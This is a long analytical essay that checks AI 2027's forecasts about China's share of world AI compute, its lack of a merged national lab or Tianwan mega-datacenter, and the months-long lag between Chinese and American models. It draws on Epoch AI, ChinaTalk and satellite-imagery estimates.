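China's share also depends on whether chips are counted by owner, location or user. For example, ByteDance rents a large cluster from Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, so its chips are American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives country shares by location but warns that location doesn't necessarily determine who uses a system. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) covers only ownership, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate dataset on the compute that leading AI developers use.

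The apparent American lead varies widely depending on the measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* projects that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses 9 to 1. Using customs data, Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. AI 2027's figure of 3M H100e refers to chips in China, so the customs data is the closest match.

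### The sum for the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest of the common estimates. It found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Each of the top American cloud companies owned more, and Google had about 25%.

China's share had also fallen over time. The H800 matched the H100 in arithmetic speed, so Chinese companies got about as much compute per dollar as American ones. Its replacement, the H20, was far weaker, and after April 2025 Chinese companies could hardly buy even that. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American cloud companies increased their combined share from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

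The 5% leaves out smuggled chips, so it is too low as an estimate of what is in China. Adding them takes three steps. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world total at just over 15M H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and its median estimate for smuggling is 660,000:

*15M × 5% = 750,000 H100e*

*750,000 + 660,000 ≈ 1.4M H100e*

*1.4M ÷ 15M ≈ 9%*

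The world total stays at 15M in the last step because it already includes the smuggled chips, which Nvidia sold before they were smuggled.

Epoch AI's later figures put sales through the end of 2025 at about 20M H100e, so 5% is now 1M. The ownership data also leaves out every Chinese chip designer except Huawei. ChinaTalk counts nine others, led by Alibaba's T-Head, and their chips together equal about 204,000 H100e. With these changes, China's total rises to 1.9M H100e, a third more than in the first sum, but its share is still about 9%.

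ChinaTalk's own count is almost the same. It includes 460,000 H100e of legally imported chips, 452,000 of smuggled chips and 904,000 of Chinese-made chips, for a total of 1.8M inside China. About 1M of rented compute brings the total to 2.8M, with a 90% interval of 1.8M to 4.8M. The 2.8M is 14% of the world total, the same share Dean gave Chinese users in late 2024.

ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on the compute that Chinese companies need to train their models and serve their users. This gives a minimum of 558,000 H100e, including a training cluster of about 128,000. ChinaTalk then assumes that China uses only 20% of its fleet at any time, because some chips are in reserve, in transit or between jobs, and again gets a total of 2.8M. That total depends directly on the 20% assumption (it would be 1.9M at 30% and 3.7M at 15%), so its agreement with the first estimate is weaker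 evidence than it seems.

The one official figure comes from a Chinese government speech, cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's article, which put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and an H100 delivers about 0.99 petaflops with 16-bit numbers. If the speech used the same precision, China had about 1.6M H100e. That is somewhat below the other estimates, possibly because officials did not count every smuggled server.

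### Did the world total follow the forecast?

Dean projected a world stock of 18M H100e at the end of 2025 but described the forecast as uncertain. Epoch AI's figure of 20M is 11% higher, so the forecast was good given that uncertainty.

The projection of 40M H100e for the end of 2026 looks too low. *AI chips*, Epoch AI's hardware research page, puts growth in computing capacity at a factor of 2.6 per year, which would turn the 2025 stock of 20M into 52M. Shipments also suggest a total above 40M. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23M H100e in 2026 and Huawei about 0.9M. Broadcom shipped 1M H100e of Google's TPU chips in the second quarter and 2M in the third. Adding these to the 2025 stock gives 47M, without counting TPUs from the other two quarters or any chips from Amazon and AMD.

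Dean expected growth to slow to 2.25 times a year. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has averaged about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Growth did slow, but less than Dean predicted. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023.

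For mid-2026, half a year of growth at Epoch AI's rate gives:

*20M × √2.6 ≈ 32M H100e*

AI 2027's figures imply a world total of 25M H100e, so its forecast of 3M for China is a 12% share. With a world total of about 33M, the same 3M would be only 9%.

### China in mid-2026

China started 2026 with about 1.9M H100e. Chinese manufacturers added roughly 430,000 in the first half of the year, assuming Huawei accounted for four fifths of their shipments. Legal imports added almost nothing, and smuggling added 120,000 if it ran at half its 2025 rate. That brings China's total to 2.4M H100e, or 8% of the world's compute.

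Smuggling is the main uncertainty about compute inside China, and rental is an even larger uncertainty about compute outside it. The table varies both. For the end of 2025, the low and high cases use the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggling, 290,000 and 1.6M H100e. For rented compute, all the cases use ChinaTalk's simulation, which has a median of 1M and a range of 600,000 to 1.8M. They hold rented compute constant over time because nobody has a figure for its growth.

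| | End of 2025 | Share of 20M | Mid-2026 | Share of 32M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In China, low | 1.5M | 7% | 2.0M | 6% |
| In China, central | 1.9M | 9% | 2.4M | 8% |
| In China, high | 2.8M | 14% | 3.8M | 12% |
| With rented compute, low | 2.1M | 10% | 2.6M | 8% |
| With rented compute, central | 2.9M | 14% | 3.4M | 11% |
| With rented compute, high | 4.6M | 23% | 5.6M | 18% |

The high case for mid-2026 draws on Nanos and colleagues of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who say that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Epoch AI's January figures imply about 0.67 kilowatts per H100e, so those chips would equal about 2.2M H100e. Nanos and colleagues also find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that much money would buy about 620,000 H100e. Adding those to the top of Epoch AI's range for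 2025 also gives 2.2M. Both estimates include chips that arrived after June, so the high case is probably a little too high for mid-2026.

The evidence for 2026 is the average price of the servers. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which China can import freely, but the shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, and only AI servers cost that much. This is good evidence that many of the machines held AI chips, though it doesn't show how many or which ones.

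Epoch AI's customs data gives a separate estimate of the compute in China, including Chinese-made chips, through the first half of 2026. A share of about 10% would be 3.2M H100e, 800,000 more than the central case. Some of the difference may come from rounding or the assumed growth of the world total. The rest could well be smuggled chips that investigators have not found but importers declared to Chinese customs, since selling them is legal in China.

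The forecast of 3M H100e in China has therefore held. The forecast 12% share was somewhat high. It is within the range of the cases above, but higher than every central estimate of the chips in China. The error has little effect on AI 2027's reasoning, because the scenario has China's share falling to 10% by August 2027. If anything, the American share rose earlier than in the scenario, which has American companies holding 70% of the world's compute in August 2027. The United States took 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

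Rented compute brings China's share back up to 11%, close to the roughly 13% that Dean projected for Chinese users. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives about 670,000 H100e as the most likely figure if press reports are accurate, which would make the share about 10%. The delay in communicating with distant data centers seems unlikely to prevent large training runs on this compute, since the chips in a run communicate mainly with each other, inside the cluster. ChinaTalk cites that delay in doubting that Chinese companies can do such runs, but Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

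### Where the chips came from

A total can be correct even when its parts are far off, so the table breaks down AI 2027's new compute by source. It compares each source with what seems to have arrived and with the researcher Erich Grunewald's forecast for 2026, made early that year.

| Source of new compute | AI 2027, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Grunewald, 2026 | Estimate, mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
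| Chinese-made chips | 53% | 25% | 70% |
| Smuggled chips | 30% | 15% | 28% |
| Legal imports | 17% | 60% | 2% |

The last column assumes 900,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips, 360,000 of smuggled ones and about 25,000 of legal imports, mostly from AMD. The total is 1.3M H100e, against 1.5M in the scenario. Legal imports account for nearly all of the shortfall. (Grunewald's 15% also includes Ascends that foreign foundries made for Huawei through intermediaries.)

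These numbers imply that China had about 1.1M H100e in mid-2025, not the 1.5M that AI 2027 assumed. Its stock more than doubled over the next year, as the scenario predicted, but everyone else's stock grew at least as fast, so China's share did not rise.

In early 2026, Grunewald forecast the opposite mix, which seemed reasonable at the time. He expected China to acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia B300s, or roughly 800,000 H100e, including 480,000 H100e from legal H200s. American policy allowed that much, since CNAS (2026) calculated that the January rule would let China acquire the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, or 2.3M if Washington allowed every newly eligible chip. But Beijing restricted imports, and Chinese companies had received at most about 100,000 H200s by late October.

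Grunewald also underestimated Huawei. He forecast 200,000 H100e of Ascends for the whole year, a quarter of his total, but Huawei shipped about 340,000 in the first six months. He expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit production. The shortage happened, but Huawei partly avoided it by using slower memory in the 950PR.

AI 2027 was closer on where China's chips would come from. It correctly ranked Chinese-made chips first, smuggled chips second and legal imports last, though it was wrong about why legal imports would be small.

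China's reliance on its own chips also means that counting chips overstates its share of compute. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, according to a 商傳媒 report on Epoch AI's customs data, so the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

### The H20 and the minimum for AI compute

AI 2027 counts the H20 among China's legal imports, but the chip fails both of Dean's tests for AI compute. Its TPP of about 2,370 is well below the minimum of 4,000, and its performance density is below the minimum of 4. Dean gives the H100 a density of 19.4, which implies a die of about 814 square millimeters. The H20 is a downgraded version of the same design, so with the same die:

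*H20 performance density: 2,370 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9*

Under Dean's definition, the H20s that AI 2027 adds to China's total should count as zero, and so should most Chinese chips from smaller designers. ChinaTalk's figures put Alibaba's chips at 0.15 H100e each and Baidu's at 0.13, below Dean's minimum of about 0.25. Among the nine designers other than Huawei, only Cambricon meets it, and only narrowly. Applying the minimum to ChinaTalk's count would remove about 380,000 of the 1.8M H100e inside China and lower China's share at the end of 2025 from 9% to 7%.

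A minimum makes some sense for training, where a company gains little from chips too weak to work together efficiently, but much less for running models. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* puts the H20 at about 20% faster than an H100 at inference because of its memory. At that rate, China's 1.5M H20s would be worth about 1.8M H100s for inference, which is eight times their value in H100e and as much as everything else in ChinaTalk's count combined.

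China probably had a larger share of the world's inference capacity than of its H100e in early 2025, when it had just finished buying H20s. That advantage has probably shrunk since. Epoch AI now also measures chips by how well they run AI agents, which accounts for memory and the links between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for arithmetic alone. Most of the extra growth came from Nvidia's and Google's newest chips, which Chinese companies could get only by smuggling or renting them.

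## Whether China merged its labs and data centers

China's share of the world's compute was a little below the forecast. In AI 2027, DeepCent's ability to stay in the race also depended on Beijing putting almost half of the country's AI compute, and later nearly all of it, behind one project. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of such a project. Chinese AI companies were still buying their own chips and competing for the same customers, and the largest Chinese data center that outsiders had identified held about 5% of the country's compute.

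The claim combines four predictions, some of which would be much easier to see from outside than others.

| Prediction | Due | Traces it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| The leadership commits fully to a race for AGI | mid-2026 | Plans and budgets built around AGI, unless the decision is secret |
| AI companies must share information | mid-2026 | Possibly none |
| Compute and researchers merge under DeepCent | almost 50% of compute by mid-2026, the best researchers by mid-2027 | Companies that lose staff, chips and products |
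| A secure mega-datacenter rises at Tianwan | power in place by mid-2026, chips at least a year later | Construction, cooling equipment and chip deliveries |

### What Beijing committed to

In AI 2027, the General Secretary distrusts software companies until mid-2026. Xi Jinping began courting them before the scenario was published. In February 2025 he held a public meeting with private entrepreneurs, including Alibaba's founder Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng. In April, three weeks after publication, he led a Politburo study session on AI. There he called for a nationwide mobilization of resources, which resembles the scenario, but also for a strong focus on applications.

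The policy that followed is mostly about applications. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI Plus plan, which covers areas including science, manufacturing and government administration. It aims for 70% integration of AI in six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an American Affairs essay on Chinese industrial policy, notes that the plan mentions neither competition nor the United States. A country could also reach the 90% target with models a year behind the frontier.

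A follow-up plan for manufacturing, from January 2026, sets more specific targets for 2027. The government wants factories to be using three to five general-purpose industrial models and 1,000 industrial AI agents, with 500 demonstration projects in industries such as steel and pharmaceuticals. American Affairs treats these numbers as signals of the central government's priorities, since local officials work out the details.

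The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, comes closer to AI 2027's prediction. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short analyses by specialists, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Paul Triolo writes that the plan organizes a broad industrial transformation around AI. He also notes that it tells officials to "explore" developing AGI and building ultra-large computing clusters.

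Those two lines are the best public evidence for the scenario's version of events, but they are weak evidence. In Chinese planning documents, "explore" usually marks an idea that officials may test. Neither line has a date, a budget or a responsible agency, whereas the targets for spreading AI have dates and percentages. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the collection, describes Beijing's signals on AGI as sparse but thinks it significant that there are any.

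The plan also promises leading companies "greater autonomy" on state-funded technology projects, according to Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They are to have more say over technical routes, partners and spending. A government about to nationalize AI research would have little reason to promise this.

The first prediction was therefore partly correct. China's leaders made AI a much higher priority roughly when AI 2027 predicted, but they committed to using AI across the economy and have published no commitment to reaching AGI first.

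### How China distributes its computing

China has a national computing policy that superficially resembles centralization. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, launched "East Data, West Compute" in 2022. Under the program, coastal cities send computing work to inland provinces with cheap power and land. A startup in Shanghai, for example, can train its model on machines in Inner Mongolia. The program has eight national hubs and ten clusters of data centers.

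Moving work inland does not mean giving it to one project. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) counts 633 large and hyperscale data centers and 60 "intelligent computing" centers in China in 2023, a year into the program. In AI 2027, the DeepCent collective starts with only half of China's compute, partly because much of the rest is similarly spread across many small clusters.

Developers chose most of the inland sites for their electricity supply. Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) describes a solar farm in the Ningxia region that supplies data centers directly. Developers planned to connect a nearby 1.5-gigawatt wind farm in September 2026 so that the data centers would also have green power at night.

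The Five-Year Plan gives Beijing more say over where new data centers go. Local governments had raced to build them with little regard for demand or the capacity of the grid, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina. The plan also continues work on a National Unified Computing Power Network, which is meant to pool computing across the country and send jobs to data centers with spare capacity. Schaefer reads this as an efficiency policy that American chip controls helped bring about, because officials can do little to speed up chip engineering but can reduce waste.

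The national network is the real policy that could most easily turn into what AI 2027 predicts. A government that can send a small company's job to an idle data center could also send a national project's jobs there, without moving any chips. In the scenario, the collective's companies split tasks between their data centers by the end of 2026. The network would work well for running models and generating training data, which divide into independent jobs. It would be far less useful for a single large training run spread over distant sites with different types of chip. So far its purpose is efficiency, and Triolo notes that the plan also aims to lower computing costs for small and medium-sized firms, which fits a policy of diffusion.

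Provincial and city governments disperse China's chips further. Officials earn promotion by delivering visible results in sectors that Beijing favors, so they compete to attract AI companies. Some offer computing vouchers, which typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting chips for training. According to American Affairs, a standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, and Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, a standard voucher would pay for eight to eleven H100s for a year, and the largest Hangzhou voucher would pay for about 63. That is enough to help a startup adapt a model, but a leading lab trains on tens of thousands of chips.

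Hangzhou also pays companies 1 million yuan for releasing a model openly and 5 million yuan for AI products for manufacturing and heavy industry, which suggests that the city values useful products more than better models. Local governments compete for central money too. The National AI Industry Investment Fund has 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion), but provinces that want a share usually have to commit their own funds.

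Electricity discounts work similarly. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. The discounts offset the chips' higher power consumption and help Huawei find customers. Any company that buys Chinese chips can apply, so the discounts don't concentrate the chips in one lab.

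### Separate companies with separate chips

In the scenario, DeepCent absorbs China's other AI companies, but the real companies have turned to private investors. Zhipu and MiniMax, two large-model startups, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Triolo expected a third, Moonshot, to follow. Listed companies have to tell shareholders about a change of control, so Beijing would struggle to merge one into a national project without a public announcement.

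These companies also compete directly. In the three weeks before Lunar New Year in February 2026, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance and Alibaba each released a new flagship model. Their market is fairly small. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. They earn this from consumer apps, model access, business and government work, licensing, and indirectly from cloud services and advertising. A merged national lab would have no reason to maintain several rival chatbots and price lists.

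Most of the evidence from after mid-2026, when AI 2027 predicted the merger would begin, comes from chip purchases. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba obtained separate American licences for H200s. Chinese officials approved imports company by company and rationed chips among the labs, although they could have sent the whole supply to one.

DeepSeek, the company most like DeepCent, is building its own data center in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026) reports that it plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips there. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so DeepSeek might come close to the scenario's level of concentration for this one type of chip. But DeepSeek would be buying the chips as a customer, and it plans to use them to serve users, not to train models. At about 0.5 H100e each, 160,000 chips come to 80,000 H100e, around 3% of the compute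 in China in mid-2026.

Outsiders can't test the prediction that Chinese companies must share information, because a secret exchange could exist and would need little more than regular meetings. Chinese labs do learn a great deal from each other publicly, since most of them publish papers and release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The government encourages this, and its 2026 work report promised support for open-source AI communities. Rivals can therefore study a good idea soon after its release. This gives China part of the benefit it gets from information sharing in the scenario, although American companies can study the same releases.

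### Estimating what is inside Horinger

The prediction about the mega-datacenter is easier to test. Computers turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment, which is visible from above, can be used to estimate a site's power use. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used this method for Epoch AI to study one of China's largest AI sites, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings.

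Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images and recorded the type, size and number of cooling units on each building. They used these to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the servers inside could use. They excluded the northern zone because its buildings had very few cooling towers. Modern AI servers need much more cooling, since they use more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings, with a total capacity of 286 megawatts for computing equipment.

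They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image seemed to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts" because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving blade shows up in several places. Three buildings were operating by August 2026, and a fourth was due to start by December.

Heat doesn't reveal which chips produce it. To estimate that, Cottier and Bye took the date on which each building opened, assumed that Huawei installed chips about four months after selling them, and used its sales at that time to work out the mix. They arrived at 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. At published speeds:

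*105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.38 ≈ 83,000 H100e*

Their own estimate for Horinger is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Even at the upper end of the interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

The buildings may not be full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in its data-center directory, uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the area and puts the computing equipment in the three running buildings at 170 megawatts. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, roughly three times the worldwide average that Epoch AI's figures imply. China has enough electricity to supply the extra power, but Huawei still needs a large building for a modest amount of compute.

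Construction has also been slow. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, the first building opened in June 2025, and the third opened in August 2026. Only one more building was under construction that month. Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028 and bring the site to 141,000 H100e. One report mentions up to 50 buildings in a second phase, but nobody has confirmed it.

After a broad search of China's main data-center hubs, Cottier and Bye found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is Huawei's campus at Wuhu, in eastern China. The other is the data-center company VNET's site at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, where DeepSeek also plans to build a data center. The table compares these sites with the scenario's Centralized Development Zone (CDZ). The figures for Ulanqab come from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) and The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans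 large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

| Site | Owner or main user | Compute in late 2026 | Expected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | possibly ByteDance | 123,000 H100e | 388,000 H100e and 700 megawatts in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Huawei, Horinger | Huawei and its cloud customers | 81,000 H100e | 141,000 H100e and 351 megawatts in early 2028 |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | DeepSeek | none | about 1 gigawatt, partly running by late 2027 or early 2028 |
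| CDZ in AI 2027 | DeepCent | unspecified | 2M H100e and 2 gigawatts in February 2027 |

The three sites that are running hold about 300,000 H100e between them, if Wuhu has around 100,000. That is an eighth of the compute in China in mid-2026, and it belongs to at least two companies. One project would need 1.2M H100e, or about ten sites like VNET's, to control almost half of China's compute, as the collective does in AI 2027.

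If VNET and DeepSeek complete their planned projects, the Ulanqab area will have about 1.7 gigawatts of AI data centers, nearly as much power as the scenario's CDZ. But the data centers would belong to competing businesses that chose the same place for its cheap power and cool climate.

### Nothing visible at Tianwan

The Tianwan nuclear plant is on the coast of Jiangsu province, at Lianyungang. Its 1.265-gigawatt seventh reactor began commercial operation on 1 December 2026, according to People's Daily's *Jiangsu : la tranche n° 7 de la centrale nucléaire de Tianwan* (2026). Enerdata's *China commissions 1.2 GW Tianwan 7 nuclear reactor* (2026) gives the whole plant's capacity as 7.8 gigawatts. AI 2027's choice of site was good in one narrow respect, because one new reactor could supply several campuses the size of Horinger. But no company or government body has announced an AI data center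 there, and no press report or satellite study has described one.

The nuclear industry would welcome such a customer. In March 2026 the chairman of China National Nuclear Power, Tianwan's main owner, publicly argued for supplying data centers with nuclear electricity. He called the combination "a win-win" because nuclear companies would gain a steady market and data centers a reliable supply (Zheng, 2026, *Nuclear power eyed as backbone for surging energy needs of smart tech*). He was trying to win customers in an industry that mostly buys its power elsewhere. In the scenario, Tianwan has enough power ready for the world's largest cluster three months later.

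Rudong county, further down the coast in the same province, is also advertising a computing hub. The Nantong government's *Rudong's energy resources drive green intelligent computing hub* (2026) promotes the county's 4.83 gigawatts of offshore wind to the data-center industry. If Beijing had reserved most new chips for Tianwan, Rudong would have little reason to hold a conference to attract data centers.

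The prediction fails even if we ignore the exact location, because no known site in China is receiving most of the country's new AI chips.

### Control without a merger

Beijing has nonetheless tightened its control over AI companies, beginning with their staff. Around 1 March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that Washington might detain them. Later that month, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. This treatment suggests that the government regards AI researchers as a national asset. But both reports came before AI 2027 was published, so they are poor evidence that the leadership changed its mind in 2026.

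Beijing has also intervened in foreign purchases of AI companies. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore. China's Ministry of Commerce began to review the deal in January 2026, and in April the government ordered the companies to undo it. So founders can no longer assume that moving their company abroad will free it from Beijing's control. This is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence because the state overrode a private company's choice of owner.

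The state also influences which chips companies use. It has told state-funded data centers to remove foreign chips and has steered scarce H200s toward training and Chinese chips toward inference. Local governments add financial incentives. The city of Beijing refunds 40% of the cost of computing on Chinese chips but only 30% on foreign ones, according to American Affairs.

All of these measures would help a government that wanted to nationalize AI research, since it would need the researchers, companies and chips to be in China. Each also has a simpler purpose. Travel limits protect secrets, the Manus decision discourages companies from leaving, and the chip rules create demand for Huawei. The measures give the state more power to order a merger, but none of them makes one lab work for another, and the state has not shown that it wants a merger.

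### A race or a policy of diffusion

Specialists disagree about what Beijing ultimately wants from AI. One view is that China treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose benefits go to whoever applies it most widely. American Affairs calls this perhaps the most influential Chinese perspective, and traces its best-known version to the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote in 2018 that AGI was decades or centuries away. This view would explain much of what China has done, including subsidizing users, setting adoption targets and encouraging companies to give their models away.

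Those who see a race can point to the chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu, who have both said their mission is to reach AGI by scaling up language models. They can also point to state research that is very different from an American lab's. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project involving the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone. The project tests the idea that AGI will come from combining large models with agents that learn by interacting with a real environment, and its backers plan to extend it nationwide. CSET considers it potentially far more important than DeepSeek's early work, and complains that hardly anyone outside China has noticed it.

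If CSET is right, observers who look for a Chinese copy of OpenBrain could miss China's actual attempt at AGI. A program based on robots, sensors and city services would be spread over many places, and part of it would look exactly like diffusion. It would still be a poor match for AI 2027, where China pursues AGI by gathering chips in one place and training larger language models.

The two sides would expect different behavior when chips are scarce. A leadership that expected AGI within a few years would give its strongest lab priority for the best chips, rush H200s through customs and hesitate to let its companies publish their models. A leadership more interested in diffusion and self-reliance would accept slower progress at the frontier to build up Huawei, and would spread chips among many companies. Beijing's behavior in 2026 fits the second description better on each of these points.

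That doesn't settle what China's leaders believe about AGI. They may take it seriously and still think a domestic chip industry has to come first, since a merged lab would remain short of chips while Huawei can't make enough. Spreading AI also produces revenue, engineers and data centers that a later national project could use. American Affairs mentions new reasons to think Party officials take superintelligence seriously, but concludes that the central government has not yet chosen a single approach. That seems the most reasonable reading, since the government's plans fund adoption, robotics and large clusters at the same time.

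### What a secret program could hide

A secret program could be quite large without outsiders noticing. Cottier and Bye can estimate how much computing power a building holds, but not what its users do with it, and even the identity of VNET's main customer is uncertain ("possibly" ByteDance). The three largest known sites hold only an eighth of China's chips, so about 2.1M H100e are elsewhere.

Beijing could, for example, reserve 50,000 H100e inside an existing campus. At Horinger's level of efficiency, this would take about 105 megawatts, as much as two of its buildings use, and the roofs would look the same. A few hundred researchers could use this compute while their employers kept releasing ordinary products. The program could do serious research, but with less than a twentieth of Colossus 2's compute.

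The project in AI 2027 would be far harder to conceal. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 implies that Huawei makes about 930,000 Ascend chips in the second half of the year. If over 80% went to the CDZ:

*930,000 × 80% ≈ 740,000 chips*

Horinger's three operating buildings hold about 113,000 chips, a total that took almost three years to reach. The CDZ would have to add six or seven times as many in six months. If the new chips each used as much power as Horinger's, they would need about 1.1 gigawatts, nearly the full output of Tianwan's new reactor, and enough cooling equipment to handle that load.

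Satellite images would probably reveal a site like that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check on data centers, because analysts can't rely on company publications alone. Anyone who wanted to avoid detection could build far from the known hubs, where Cottier and Bye did not look, or divide the chips among many ordinary buildings, though dividing them would give up much of the benefit of one secure site.

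The chip shortage created by the site would be even harder to hide. DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent and every other buyer of Ascend chips would have to share the remaining fifth of Huawei's output, and Huawei's cloud business would have almost nothing to install. These companies complained of a chip shortage in the second half of 2026, but DeepSeek was running a commercial service on the newest Ascends and Huawei was still filling buildings at Horinger.

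## How far Chinese models lag American ones

Chinese models stayed about as close to American ones as AI 2027 predicted, although Chinese AI companies did not merge as they do in the scenario. In the scenario, DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's best in mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project puts China three to six months behind through 2028. Estimates based on released models put the best Chinese lab three to eight months behind in the spring and summer of 2026, with most between four and seven.

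AI 2027 also predicts that by early 2026 an open-weight model will match Agent-0, OpenBrain's public model of 2025. That was roughly right too. Both verdicts apply to public models, and the real gap is probably wider because American labs have unreleased models.

### Turning scores into months

To calculate a lag, an analyst chooses a score, finds the first American and the first Chinese model to reach it, and counts the time between their release dates. The score often comes from an index that combines many tests, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI reports that the best available ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

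Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, is a good example. It scored 151.6 in a table that Epoch AI published in May. The first American model to reach that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5:

*18 November 2025 to 20 April 2026 = 153 days, or 5.0 months*

This calculation starts from the Chinese model's score and looks back. An analyst can also start from an American model's score and look forward. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 when it came out on 7 August 2025. The GLM-5.1 model from Z.ai (the company also known as Zhipu) came within a tenth of a point on 7 April 2026, but no Chinese model in the table reached 150 until K2.6 and one of Alibaba's models did so on 20 April:

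*7 August 2025 to 20 April 2026 = 256 days, or 8.4 months*

The same Chinese release is therefore five or eight months behind on the same index, depending on the direction of measurement. Looking back from a Chinese model to the first American model that passed its score gives the shorter lag, and looking forward from an American model to the first Chinese model that passed its score gives the longer one. The first model to pass a score usually passes it by some margin, which shortens the lag when that model is American and lengthens it when that model is Chinese.

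The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom, K2.6 would be 8.4 months behind even measured by looking back, and at the top it would be level with the best American model of that week. The errors probably affect all models in a similar way, so the comparison is more reliable than this range implies, but a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

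Lags also grow between releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag back from the day its weights became public, using the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The initial lag is only 52 days if counted back from 23 October, when Moonshot first offered the model to customers.

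Raschka and several others compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. In 2026 this made little difference, because the best open-weight models were Chinese and the best closed ones were American. Alibaba's strongest closed model in Epoch AI's May table scored 1.4 points below Moonshot's open K2.6. The best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release, so American companies that publish their weights were about three months behind Moonshot.

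### From R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The table lists the main Chinese releases up to April 2026 and compares each one's score with earlier American scores. The scores come from several versions of Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI revises its scores as it adds tests, in one case by almost two points.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First American model to reach the score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 | OpenAI o1, 17 December 2024 | 1.1 months |
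| DeepSeek R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | OpenAI o1, 17 December 2024 | 5.3 months |
| Alibaba Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | OpenAI o3, 16 April 2025 | 3.3 months |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | OpenAI o3, 16 April 2025 | 7.5 months |
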